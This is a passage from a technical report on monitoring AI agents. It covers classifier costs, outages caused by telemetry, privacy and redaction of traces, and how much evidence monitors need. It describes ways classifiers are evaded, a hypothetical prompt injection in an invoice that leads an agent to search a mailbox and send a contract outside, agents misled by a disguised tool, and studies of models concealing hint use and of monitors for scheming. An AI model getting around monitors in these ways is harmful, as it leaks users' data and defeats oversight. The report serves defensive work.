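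The first version used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output, and added 23.7% to the computation required. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) calculated this figure by using the average length of 1,000 randomly sampled Claude.ai exchanges to estimate how much text each classifier would have to process.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the versions that followed. Attackers had found ways to split a harmful request across harmless-looking pieces, or to have the model reply in a code that made sense only alongside the prompt. The team therefore replaced the earlier pair of classifiers with a single "exchange" classifier that reads the prompt and reply together. It was harder to fool but needed 50% more computation.

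The team then put a smaller classifier in front of the main one and set it to pass on about 10% of traffic. The smaller classifier uses about a third as much compute. If the main classifier uses 1 unit per exchange, the formula gives 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, which matches the share that Cunningham and colleagues report. Passing on fewer exchanges would therefore have saved little, and the team needed a first check that used less compute.

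They found one in the model's own activations, the numbers it already computes to produce its reply. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many. In Anthropic's production system, the probe forwards 5.5% of traffic, so the formula gives about 0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055 units. This is about an eighth of the previous 0.43, which matches the reduction the team reports.

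| System | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.019 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.009 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.009 |
| Probe, then a classifier combined with the probe | 3.5 | 0.005 |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1% to computing, which its table supports, since 3.5% of 23.7% is about 0.8%. But the two headline percentages have different baselines. The 1% is an estimate for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0, a large model that needs a lot of computing, and the same classifier always adds a smaller percentage to a model that needs more. Part of the reduction came from newer classifiers and faster software. The updated main classifier alone cut the added computing to a third,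 before the team introduced a lighter first stage.

Both performance and cost improved, although the last column is based on small numbers. The testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the first system, two in the second, five in the third and one in the fourth. False alarms were also rare, since the production system flagged only 0.05% of queries in a month-long trial on live traffic.

These results show that checking every exchange can be cheap, but they apply to a narrower task than monitoring an agent. The classifiers search traffic to and from the model for a few kinds of dangerous knowledge. They receive no process, network or identity records, so they would not detect the compromised email tool in the earlier example. An AI agent's harmful actions may also be harder to recognise than instructions for making a nerve agent, because whether an action is harmful depends more on context.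 Customers of a closed model can't use a probe, so they have to pay for a separate classifier. Their overhead is closer to the 25% that Anthropic estimated for Haiku and Sonnet, unless a simpler check can screen the traffic first.

### Outages caused by monitoring

On 11 December 2024, a new telemetry service took down ChatGPT, OpenAI's programming interface and its video generator Sora, according to the company's account of the outage, *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*. OpenAI runs its services on Kubernetes, software that spreads programs across large groups of machines called clusters. Each cluster has a control plane that administers it. OpenAI had installed the telemetry service on every machine to collect more detailed measurements of the control planes.

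The service's configuration made every machine send resource-intensive requests to the control plane, and each request took more work in a larger cluster. The total load therefore grew roughly with the square of the number of machines. OpenAI had tried the service on a test cluster the day before and found no problem, but a cluster twenty times that size would have had about 400 times the load. OpenAI had also checked the service's processor and memory use, but not the load it put on the control plane.

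Programs in the cluster relied on the control plane to look up each other's addresses. Each machine cached recent addresses for up to about 20 minutes, so everything seemed to work while the installation continued. When the cached addresses expired, programs could no longer find each other. All the machines then requested new addresses, which increased the load further.

OpenAI's alerts went off at 3:13 pm Pacific time, and engineers identified the cause by 3:16. To remove the service, they needed the control plane, which was too overloaded to accept their commands. They regained access by shrinking clusters, blocking requests and adding capacity. The first cluster recovered at 4:36 and the last at 7:38, more than four hours after customers first noticed the problem. Affected customers bore the whole disruption in one afternoon, although an outage of that length once a year amounts to only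 0.05% of the year and would look negligible next to a 3% slowdown.

Earlier the same year, a security sensor had caused a much wider failure. CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor runs partly inside the Windows kernel on customers' machines, and the company regularly sends it new detection rules. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), one type of rule could refer to 21 input values, but the sensor supplied only 20. Earlier rules had accepted anything in the 21st place, so the sensor never read the missing value and tests didn't expose the mistake. On 19 July, a new rule required a specific value there, which made the sensor read past the end of its list and crashed Windows.

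CrowdStrike released the rule at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices. This was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to large organisations that provide essential services. Ten days later, CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online.

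CrowdStrike did not release its rules in stages at the time. It now sends each new rule to small groups of machines first and lets customers decide when and where to accept updates. It also added the missing check on the length of the list.

The kernel's verifier should make an eBPF sensor much less likely to fail in this way. But it would not have prevented OpenAI's outage, in which the telemetry service worked as configured and overloaded another system. An overlay for agents could cause the same problem in many ways. The minimum set of records includes a daily snapshot of every agent's configuration, for example. If 5,000 agents all request theirs from the cloud account at midnight, the requests may exceed the account's limits and block the agents' own work. Spreading the snapshots over the day would avoid this at almost no cost. The operator also needs a way to switch off the sensors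 that doesn't depend on the systems they might overload.

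## What does monitoring cost in privacy and confidentiality?

Full content capture gives an operator a second copy of almost everything the agent reads, stored in a different place from the original and accessible to different people. Some of its contents get there by accident. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) describes a debugging step that runs `ps`, which lists the processes on a machine and the commands that started them. One of those commands contains an Azure access key. Nobody typed the key into a prompt or asked the agent to find it, but it is now part of the conversation, so the harness sends it to the model provider on later turns and content capture writes it to the log.

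File paths can also reveal confidential information, even if the agent never opens the file. One of Xia and Park's examples, `/Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf`, names a user, a company and a person who may be laid off.

### Whose data is in the trace?

Suppose Maya Okafor, who works in accounts, asks an agent with access to her mailbox which invoices are overdue and why. The agent searches for "overdue" and opens a dozen messages. With content capture on, the trace might contain the following.

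| Whose data | What the trace holds |
|---|---|
| Maya | Her request, her account, the time she was working, and private messages that matched the search |
| A colleague | An expense claim with a hotel receipt |
| A supplier's bookkeeper | An apology that the invoice is late because she was in hospital |
| A self-employed electrician | His home address and bank details |
| A customer | A complaint that mentions his debts |
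| Maya's employer | A lawyer's advice about a disputed bill, and a password that someone once forwarded |
| A supplier | Prices that it offers to nobody else |

Only Maya chose to use the agent. The bookkeeper wrote to one person about her illness and has no way of knowing that a monitoring system also stored her message. If the agent opened the message on the third turn of a twelve-turn task and the log keeps every prompt in full, the log contains ten copies, one as a tool result and one in each of the nine later prompts. Deleting the original email does not remove any of them.

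Researchers who publish agent traces work hard to keep private information out of them. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a collection of failed agent runs, used only predefined tasks with no real users. The researchers then filtered out file paths and possible personal identifiers automatically and inspected every released trace by hand. Inspection by hand is feasible for a few hundred traces, but not for a company that runs 10,000 tasks a day.

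Monitoring also reduces employees' privacy because the log shows when each person starts work, what they don't understand, and how often they ask the agent for help. Some may respond by moving sensitive questions to a personal account, where the operator has no records.

For companies, the main risk is that their code, prices and plans reach another firm's servers. *LLM-Redactor* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) considers several ways that prompts could leak after they leave the user's machine. For example, an insider could read the model provider's logs, a subpoena could force the provider to hand them over, or a component in the application could send prompt metadata to an outside monitoring company. An operator who sends traces to a log vendor creates another set of logs that could be exposed by an insider or a subpoena.

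### Log stores as targets

Breaking into a central log store can expose far more than breaking into one person's laptop, because the store may hold text from every agent in the company, already indexed for searching. An attacker could also use any credentials in it to get into other systems. The store needs many connections, since every sensor has to write to it and analysts have to read from it.

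In January 2025, the security company Wiz reported that it had found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek open to the internet without a password. The database held more than a million log entries, including chat histories and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz contacted the company, but others may have found it first.

OpenAI disclosed a milder case that November. An attacker had exported data from Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used on the website for its API. The data included customers' names, email addresses and approximate locations, which are useful for phishing. According to OpenAI, no prompts, passwords or keys leaked, presumably because Mixpanel never received them. Although the two cases differ in many ways, the harm in each depended heavily on what the store contained. Text that the operator never sends to a store can't leak from it, even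 if the access controls fail.

### The defaults in Claude Code and Cowork

In April 2026, Niemi reported that two Anthropic products had opposite defaults. Claude Code redacted prompts and tool arguments unless the operator asked for them, while Cowork "includes full details automatically". An operator who set up both the same way could therefore have received text from Cowork but not from Claude Code.

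The account of Claude Code is still accurate, but Cowork has changed. By late June, Anthropic described Cowork's default as metadata only. A November version of Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* adds that some older releases of the desktop app send content when the operator hasn't configured the setting. Niemi may therefore have been right at the time, and a company with old installations may still be collecting text without having chosen to.

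| | Claude Code | Cowork, current versions |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt text | Off; only the length | Off |
| Model's replies | Off, but turned on along with prompts unless the operator sets them separately | Off, but turned on along with prompts |
| Tool arguments | Off | Off |
| Sent regardless | Email address of a user signed in with a Claude account | The same, plus the paths of connected folders and the text of API errors |

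Logs that record only metadata can still include private information. A connected folder may be named after a client or a lawsuit. Anthropic warns that an API error message can repeat part of the request that caused it, and advises operators to filter these messages in their own systems.

Claude Code's switches also vary greatly in what they release. One adds tool arguments to events, and another adds file contents and command output to traces. The broadest exports the raw requests to the model, which contain the whole conversation, including the system prompt and tool results. An operator who wants to collect prompts but mask them before storage has to mask both `prompt` and `prompt_text`, because Anthropic puts the same text in both fields.

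### The law on keeping and deleting logs

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. Companies that supply or use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, so an agent that ranks job applicants would probably count, while the invoice agent probably wouldn't.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

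However, under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, an organisation may collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, must not reuse it for an incompatible purpose, and must not keep it longer than necessary. Network security is an accepted reason to process personal data, but only as far as is strictly necessary and proportionate. A company could therefore justify searching Maya's trace for signs of an injected instruction, but would find it much harder to justify using the trace to rate her productivity.

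People can also ask an organisation to erase their data. The right has exceptions, including for data that the organisation must keep by law or needs for a legal claim. To honour a request from the bookkeeper, Maya's employer would first have to find all ten copies of her message.

Workplace law adds conditions. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an employee whose employer had read his private messages. It told national courts to check whether the employer gave advance notice, how far the monitoring went, and whether a less intrusive method would have worked. In Germany, a works council has a say when an employer introduces technical systems that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, and a system that logs every prompt would almost certainly qualify.

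The AI Act and the GDPR conflict less than they first appear to. For most high-risk systems, the Act requires a record of relevant events, not a copy of all the text, and its six-month minimum retention period doesn't apply where data protection law requires something else. A log close to the minimum set proposed earlier would probably satisfy both laws for many agents. Recording all content is harder to defend, and an operator who wants to do it should be able to explain which attacks the minimum set would miss.

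Even if an operator promises to delete records after 30 days, a court can order it to keep them. In May 2025, a US magistrate judge in the New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted themselves. OpenAI says its duty to keep new data ended that September. A later order required OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

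### Redaction at the source

Redaction removes sensitive text before a record leaves the agent's machine. The simplest method searches for fixed patterns, such as the format of an email address. Agyemang and colleagues tested this on artificial prompts and found that it caught every email address and Amazon access key, but missed every personal name, street address and password. Adding Presidio, a widely used detector that also recognises names from context, cut the share of personal names missed from 100% to 12%. The combination still missed 80% of employee IDs, which have a different format in each company.

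Indirect descriptions are even harder to detect. One test phrase, "the CFO of Acme Corp whose wife works at the competitor", identifies a person without naming them. In prompts of this kind, 95% of the sensitive passages survived at least partly. That figure counts any surviving fragment of four or more characters, so it overstates how many people a reader could identify, but it still shows that name detection helps little here.

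Redaction can also remove the evidence needed to detect a fault while leaving people identifiable. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, ran simulated agents on customer databases and introduced faults, including 60 in which an agent handled the wrong customer's records. They then removed identifying text from the traces in various ways. A diagnostic program detected all 60 of these faults in the original traces. It detected none when the text was redacted by pattern matching or when the fields known to hold identities were deleted, because it could no longer compare the customer in the request with the customer in the records.

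A simple matching program could still pick out the requested customer from a list of 32 in more than 220 of 240 runs. Copies of the customer's email address or account number remained elsewhere in the trace, some encoded in a notification. The data was artificial and the faults were not attacks, but a monitor looking for a support agent that reads the wrong customer's file also has to match details in the trace to a customer.

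Other evidence suggests that monitoring without content weakens security more for some tasks than for others. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) compared detectors by the probability that they score an attacked session higher than a normal one, which would be 0.5 for random guessing. Detectors that used only metadata, such as tool names and response lengths, reached about 0.64. Those that also used the text of arguments and responses reached at least 0.89, and the best reached 0.975.

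Most attacks in this test altered what tools received or returned without changing which tools the agent called, so the metadata contained little evidence of them. The attacked sessions also all came from one model, while the normal ones came from eight, so the text detectors may have scored somewhat higher by recognising that model's style. Zavrak found that using the same tasks in both training and testing inflated the metadata score from 0.64 to 0.90, because the detector had learned the tasks and not the attacks.

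Redaction lowers performance much less when the aim is to link attacks to one another. *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (2026) presents a method for judging whether two sessions belong to the same attacker's campaign. On a similar scale, the method scored 0.818 with full records, 0.784 without prompts, and 0.819 without tool arguments and responses. Losing half of the tool events lowered the score further, to 0.757. A company could therefore share redacted records with others to trace a known campaign, but would find it harder to detect the first attack in them.

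### One redacted event

Suppose Maya's agent is Claude Code, connected to her mail through an MCP server, and an instruction hidden in an invoice makes it search her mailbox at night. The values below are invented. The right-hand column shows what the operator receives by default.

```
                TOOL DETAILS ON                 DEFAULT
event           tool_result                     tool_result
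time            02:41:09                        02:41:09
user            m.okafor@firm.example           m.okafor@firm.example
prompt ID       p_771                           p_771
tool            mail server, search_messages    mcp_tool
arguments       query: "bank details"           (absent)
                return: full text
outcome         success                         success
duration        4,210 ms                        4,210 ms
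result size     92,400 bytes                    92,400 bytes
```

If Maya's mail searches usually return about 3,000 bytes and happen during the day, the redacted event still stands out. Forty more like it under the same prompt ID would be strong evidence that something was copying her mailbox, and an analyst could act on that without reading her email.

But an attacker who wants only one contract leaves no such sign. The agent makes one search of ordinary size during office hours, then emails the contract to an outside address. Both calls appear in the redacted log as `mcp_tool`, so the operator can't tell that the second one sent anything, let alone whether the contract went to an outsider or, at Maya's request, to her manager.

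For calls like this one, a few derived facts would recover much of what redaction loses. The harness could record that a call sent a message outside the company, that the message had one attachment, and that the recipient's address didn't appear in the user's request. Xu and colleagues tested such facts. The software that prepared each trace replaced the customer's name with a record of whether the data belonged to the requested customer. With these traces, the diagnostic program repaired every fault, and the matching program identified nobody.

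Derived facts are limited because someone has to choose them in advance. A separately written diagnostic program repaired all 42 faults using the original traces but only 39 using these facts, partly because the facts left out a setting it needed. Derived facts also won't describe an attack method that nobody anticipated.

### Hashes and replacement tokens

The minimum set of records uses hashes instead of documents. A hash function can't be run backwards, but anyone with a hash can hash a list of guesses and look for a match. A good graphics card can exceed a billion guesses a second. At a billion a second, trying all 10 billion possible ten-digit phone numbers takes ten seconds, while trying every possible value of a random 128-bit key would take about 10²² years.

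An attacker can recover even a long text from its hash if there are few enough plausible guesses to try them all. If an attacker knows the template of a dismissal letter and the names of 5,000 employees, 5,000 hashes will reveal who received one. Claude Code can export a hash of a company's settings so that an operator can check that all machines follow the same policy. Anthropic makes this export optional because someone could recover a short policy by hashing guesses.

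A keyed hash prevents this by mixing a secret key into the calculation. Only someone with the key can test guesses, so the operator should store the key separately from the logs. The operator can still check whether a known malicious file appears in the log, but an outside investigator needs the operator's help to do so.

Keyed hashes can also serve as replacement tokens, which stand for a hidden value throughout a log. Xia and Park's SlotGuard makes them as follows:

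token = HMAC(k, type || value)

HMAC is a standard keyed hash, k is a key that changes with each session, and the type might be "email" or "file path". The same address gets the same token throughout a session, so an analyst can see that a message went to the person who wrote the invoice without learning who that person is. SlotGuard replaces passwords and keys with fake ones in the same format and restores the real values only on the user's machine when a tool needs them.

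SlotGuard changes the text the model reads as well as the text that is logged, so it also protects the data from the model provider. Crudely redacting what the model reads can make the agent fail. In a test of 200 tasks, replacing each value with a generic label cut the agent's success rate to 2.5% for all four models, because the agent no longer had usable paths or commands. With SlotGuard, the agent completed 89.5–100% of the tasks, compared with 93.5–100% on the original text. SlotGuard also removed all 852 credentials that Xia and Park had planted in artificial transcripts, although it can't guarantee finding every secret in real ones.

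How long a token stays the same affects both privacy and security. When Xu and colleagues used the same tokens across all runs, a linking program could perfectly identify which traces shared a customer and input data. With new tokens for each run, its score ranged from 0.50 (chance) to 0.96, depending on the workflow. But an investigator following an attack over several weeks also wants to link traces across runs. One compromise is to change the tokenization key each session but keep the old keys in a separate, restricted system, so that someone with a good reason can join the sessions later.

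Someone also has to be able to turn tokens back into the original values. Agyemang and colleagues' software keeps its list of replacements only in memory and discards it after each request. This protects privacy well, but a security team that finds stolen invoices going to "EMAIL_1" needs the real address. If the operator keeps the list, it becomes a small but very sensitive database.

Hashes also let an operator erase a message without breaking a hash chain, provided that each record in the chain contains only the message's hash and the message itself is stored separately. Adding a long random value to the message before hashing, and deleting that value along with the message, stops anyone from testing guesses against the remaining hash.

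### Restricting access, time and detail

Splitting access is probably the best remedy for most companies. Text would go in the separate store described earlier, which analysts would open only for a particular case, with a record of who opened it. Cowork offers something close to this, since a company can stream metadata to its security team and, on an Enterprise plan, retrieve full session transcripts on request. But a monitor restricted to metadata may never raise the alert that would give an analyst a reason to open the text.

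An automatic monitor could instead read the text as it passes and save only its verdict. The operator could run it inside a trusted execution environment to prevent administrators from reading the text. The monitor could catch the hidden instruction without creating an archive, but when researchers discover a new kind of attack, the security team can't search last month's text for it. Deleting stored text after a short time has the same weakness, which matters most for attacks that plant something in an agent's memory to take effect later.

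Aggregate analysis, such as counting refused tool calls per team, exposes individuals least and suits questions about trends, but it is of little use for finding a single bad task. Counts can also identify people. In Xu and colleagues' tests, someone who already knew how many records each customer had could identify the requested customer from the row counts alone in 97 of 240 runs. This result was the same for all 15 ways of preparing the trace. Removing seven count fields from the version with derived facts prevented this identification without reducing the original program's repairs.

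Network records can also expose private information. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (2025) reports that the sequence of sites an agent visits while browsing the web to answer a question, together with the size and timing of its traffic, can be enough to reconstruct hidden prompts and infer things about the user. An operator who stores no text but keeps every destination still holds personal data and should protect it as such.

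### Monitoring an agent's use of personal data

Monitoring can also protect people's privacy from the agent. *AUDAGENT* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) describes AudAgent, a tool that runs on the user's own machine and checks whether an agent follows its provider's privacy policy when handling personal data.

It first turns the policy into rules. Four language models read the document separately and list each type of data, how the company collects it, what it is for, who may receive it and how long the company keeps it. AudAgent accepts an item if enough of the models find it. If M models each judge correctly with probability α, independently of one another, and m of them support an item, the probability that the item belongs is

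1 / (1 + ((1 − α)/α)^(2m − M)).

If four models are each right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently, a three-to-one majority is right 94% of the time. Real models share training data and tend to make the same mistakes, so the true figure is probably lower.

While the agent works, AudAgent reads its traffic, uses Presidio to find personal data, and compares each use with the rules. In one test, a user gave an agent details about a friend, Bob, and asked it to find more and save a contact profile. Anthropic's policy allowed the agent to process Bob's data, but the user had added a rule against sending certain personal email addresses to outside tools. The rule protected Bob, who wasn't using the agent and may not have known about it. AudAgent flagged the search request that contained his address, and in its blocking mode it can stop such a request.

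In another test, agents based on Claude, GPT-4o, Gemini and DeepSeek all refused to put the user's US Social Security number into a web search. When Zheng, Chen and Hu disguised the search tool as one that saves a file, the GPT-4o agent still refused, the DeepSeek agent warned the user and asked for confirmation, and the Claude and Gemini agents went ahead. A built-in rule in AudAgent blocked the number for all four. These models are old, so their ranking is weak evidence about current ones, but the test shows why a check on outgoing data is useful: an agent that relies on a tool's description can be misled into sending data to the wrong place.

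AudAgent greatly simplifies policies. It reduces every stated purpose to "relevant" or "irrelevant" to the task. It estimates how long an agent keeps data based on when the data last reappears in the traffic, so it can't detect whether a provider has deleted data from its own servers. It also misses whatever Presidio misses, so an unusual employee ID could pass without a warning. It must read everything the agent sends and receives, which makes it as intrusive as any monitor in this report, but the records stay on the machine of the person they mostly concern.

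## How much telemetry is enough?

Storing an agent's records is cheap compared with running the agent, but every extra field can expose someone's data and gives a monitor more to misread. How much to collect therefore depends on what each added record helps catch. Researchers have begun to measure this by giving monitors different amounts of evidence about the same runs.

### Do more records catch more?

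Access to a model's reasoning often helps a monitor. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gave openly available models misleading hints and checked whether they acknowledged using them. In 55.4% of the cases where the reasoning acknowledged a hint, the answer did not, so a monitor that read only answers would have missed those cases. In 11.8% of the cases where a hint influenced the model, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged it.

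*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap in models that pass text through the same internal stages several times. Monitors did much worse when they saw only the final answer than when they saw the reasoning or the full exchange. Both studies used questions with planted hints, so they don't show how much reasoning text would help a monitor catch an agent that copies files.

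In another test, language models predicted leaks no better from an agent's reasoning than from its input. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) asked two models to predict whether an agent was about to leak a secret. They read the reasoning that the agent wrote just before its reply, with the secret masked. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, one scored 0.60 and the other 0.36. A probe on the agent's activations during the same reasoning scored 0.93, so the evidence was available, but these two monitors couldn't extract it from the text. One of them was GPT-5-nano, a small model, and a stronger one might do better.

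Monitors can also fail to use evidence they already have. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, tested monitors on a simulated assistant that sometimes gave one customer another customer's data. In the easiest version, the leaked value was of the wrong kind, such as a blood group in place of a delivery address. A 20-line program caught every leak without a false alarm, but nine language models averaged only 60.9% balanced accuracy (the average of the share of leaks caught and the share of clean replies passed). Xu then added one sentence to the instructions, asking whether the value was the right kind for the field. With no extra telemetry, the average for the seven models in that test rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. The models included older ones such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so current monitors may need less help.

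### Detecting a fault and finding its cause

An investigator usually needs more telemetry than a monitor does. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) simulated agents that had to update a particular record, such as a support ticket. In the faulty runs, an early step picked the wrong reference, later steps followed it correctly, and a final check found that the wrong record had changed. Five language models read different versions of the same 312 runs.

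When the models had only the generic fields that map directly onto OpenTelemetry's conventions, they detected almost every fault but found the step that caused it at most 0.5% of the time. Nearly all of them identified the later step that updated the wrong record as the cause. The next table shows the results of Zhu and Pu removing particular kinds of information from the full trace on 144 of the faulty runs.

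| What the models received | Correct cause, lowest to highest of five models |
|---|---|
| Full trace | 40–100% |
| Full trace without tool data and state changes | 81–100% |
| Full trace without the sources that references point to | 9–66% |
| Full trace without the agent's decision | 0% |
| Only identities, decisions, sources and the final check's evidence | 86–100% |

Removing tool data left four of the five models at least as accurate, and the weakest model's accuracy rose from 40% to at least 81%. Zhu and Pu suggest that details of later steps can distract a model from the original mistake. The configuration in the last row did well with far fewer fields than the full trace, so the choice of fields mattered more than their number.

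The near-perfect detection rates won't carry over to most attacks, because each of these faults ended in a failed check. If an agent steals a contract, every step may succeed, and Zavrak's tests suggest that a monitor without the text of tool calls would often miss the theft. The table also doesn't justify dropping tool data from a security log, because that data includes the recipients of emails.

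Finding the cause of a failure is much harder in more realistic runs. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* used 220 failed runs from three real agent systems. A model that could search the full traces identified the responsible part of the system 66% of the time, but the decisive step only 30% of the time. Without the agents' inputs and the system descriptions, these figures fell to 54% and 17%. With full traces, allowing parts of the task to be rerun raised accuracy on the decisive step from 30% to 33%.

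### Records that mislead

An added record can improve a monitor's score without making it better at evaluating the reasoning itself. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, asked eight models to find mistakes in written reasoning, with and without a trusted copy of the correct answer. Having the answer raised average balanced accuracy from 0.637 to 0.796. The monitors became better at catching mistakes that led to a wrong answer, but the study found no evidence that they became better at catching flawed reasoning that reached the right answer.

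For an agent, the equivalent of a trusted answer might be a record that the summary reached the finance manager. That record would help a monitor notice a failed task, but it wouldn't show whether the agent had leaked the invoices while producing a correct summary. In another experiment, Yeadon and colleagues gave the monitors a false reference answer. The share of sound traces that the monitors flagged rose by 58 percentage points, and they usually identified a particular reasoning step as wrong. A false entry in a trusted log could therefore lead a monitor to produce a detailed accusation against an agent that did nothing wrong.

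Accurate but incomplete records can cause false alarms. In the fault tests by Shah and Kathrotia described earlier, a monitor that read OpenTelemetry's generative-AI spans flagged 42 of 120 clean tasks. The spans contained no lasting record of approvals, so the monitor flagged privileged actions that someone had approved. A monitor that read only tool calls flagged no clean tasks, but it caught 20 of the 120 faults, slightly fewer than the monitor that read spans. A monitor that read Shah and Kathrotia's own records, which include approvals, also flagged no clean tasks.

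Xu derives a condition for when an extra comparison is worthwhile. The monitor runs the same request twice, changing only another customer's private data, and raises an alert if the replies differ. Comparing only the requested field caught 99.7% of leaks in that field and flagged 0.9% of clean runs, but it caught 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. Comparing the whole reply caught 90.4% of those other leaks but flagged 75.7% of clean runs, because models often word the same reply differently.

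Suppose the monitor's existing comparisons cover a share P of all leaks. A new one covers an additional share p, and differs harmlessly between clean runs with probability q. Adding it improves balanced accuracy only if

p(1 − q)/q > P.

If the existing comparisons cover 80% of leaks and a new one would cover another 10%, adding it raises balanced accuracy only if its false-alarm rate q is below about 11%. But balanced accuracy gives clean runs and leaks equal weight. In live traffic, clean runs may outnumber leaks by 100,000 to one, so even a false-alarm rate far below 11% can make the new comparison useless.

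### Ten bad sessions in a million

Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions and ten of them are bad. Its monitor detects 95% of bad sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of good ones. The monitor will raise about 9.5 true alarms and 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real.

Collecting more records may raise the detection rate to 99%, but that would add only 0.4 true alarms. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would remove 900 false alarms and, at ten minutes per alarm, save the company 150 hours of review.

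Adding a monitor on a second layer can improve results further if its mistakes are independent of the first monitor's. Suppose both have the same detection and false-alarm rates, and the company investigates only sessions that both flag. The second monitor keeps 95% of the true alarms and 0.1% of the false ones, which leaves about nine true alarms and one false one. The company could instead investigate every session that either monitor flags, which would catch almost every bad session but produce twice as many false alarms as one monitor alone.

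| Arrangement | True alarms | False alarms | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 9.5 | 1,000 | 168 hours |
| Two independent monitors, both must flag | 9.0 | 1 | 1.7 hours |
| Two independent monitors, either may flag | 10.0 | 2,000 | 335 hours |
| Both must flag, but the second repeats 30% of the first's false alarms | 9.0 | 300 | 52 hours |

The last row is probably closer to what most companies would get. Review time still falls by two-thirds, but the reviewers face 300 false alarms instead of one.

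### Why two monitors often make the same mistakes

Two monitors that read the same record can't be fully independent. For example, if a compromised email tool steals invoices and the harness's trace doesn't record the theft, two monitors that read only that trace will both miss it. Using a better model or adding a third monitor that reads the same trace won't help.

Xu uses a standard result from statistics to put a limit on such monitors:

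balanced accuracy ≤ 1/2 + TV/2

The total variation distance (TV) measures how much the traces of good and bad runs differ. It is 0 if both kinds of run produce the same traces equally often, and 1 if they have no traces in common. If TV is 0.4, no monitor can exceed 70% accuracy on an equal mix of good and bad runs. The limit also applies to several monitors combined, since their joint verdict is calculated from the same trace. An operator can raise the limit only by adding evidence that differs between good and bad runs, such as the mail service's log.

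Running the same monitor again helps even less. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) tested monitors that read agents' actions but not their reasoning. A monitor's repeated scores for the same session varied little compared with the uncertainty from the choice of test sessions, so a second run would usually repeat a false alarm.

Monitors at different layers can also raise the same false alarms. When a security engineer asks an agent to test a login page, the agent's reasoning mentions attacks, the kernel sensor records unusual programs, and the network sensor records a burst of connections. All three monitors may flag the session, although the engineer had permission to run the test. Recording that permission would clear such sessions much more efficiently than adding another sensor.

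### Keeping a sample

Sampling reduces what the operator has to store, but the result depends on what the software samples. If it keeps each event independently with probability p, an attack of m events leaves at least one record with probability

1 − (1 − p)^m

but leaves a complete record only with probability p^m.

The staged theft that AgentSight recorded came to 37 events after merging. The table compares keeping a random share of events with keeping the same share of whole sessions, assuming sessions are similar in size.

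| Share kept | At least one of 37 events, sampling events | All 37 events, sampling events | All 37 events, sampling sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (p = 0.1) | 98% | 10⁻³⁷ | 10% |
| 0.1% (p = 0.001) | 3.6% | 10⁻¹¹¹ | 0.1% |

Event sampling at 10% has a 98% chance of keeping at least one of the 37 events, but on average it would keep only 3.7, and most of those would look like ordinary work. To connect the injected web page to the theft, an investigator needs at least the record of the page and the record of the data leaving. Event sampling keeps both only 1% of the time, while session sampling at the same rate keeps both 10% of the time.

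Srikumar and Nguyen point out that network security moved to sampling, such as logging one packet in a thousand. Sampling works well for measuring traffic and finding large transfers. The compromised email tool sent 2.3 megabytes, or roughly 1,600 packets, so a one-in-a-thousand sample would include at least one of them about 80% of the time. But a stolen password fits in a single packet, which the sample would miss 99.9% of the time.

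For agents, storing each session temporarily and deciding at the end whether to keep it works better. The software keeps every session with an alert, a refused call, a new outside recipient or a changed permission, along with a random sample of the rest. It can still discard an attack that triggers none of these rules. It also needs enough temporary storage for every session in progress and must apply the rules before deleting anything.

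The random sample reveals common problems that the rules miss, but it can't show that there are no rare attacks. If reviewers read n random sessions and find nothing wrong, the true rate of bad sessions could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that fewer than one session in 100,000 is bad would take about 300,000 clean reviews. At ten minutes each, that is 50,000 hours, or about 25 years for one person working full time.

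Staged attacks are a more practical test. METR is developing an evaluation called SHUSHCAST that tests whether monitors catch agents doing side tasks. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) suggests using such measurements to decide how much monitoring an agent needs, and what kind. For example, an operator could run the same staged attacks with and without recording prompt text, and keep recording it only if it improves detection enough to justify the loss of privacy. The result would apply only to the kinds of attack the operator staged.

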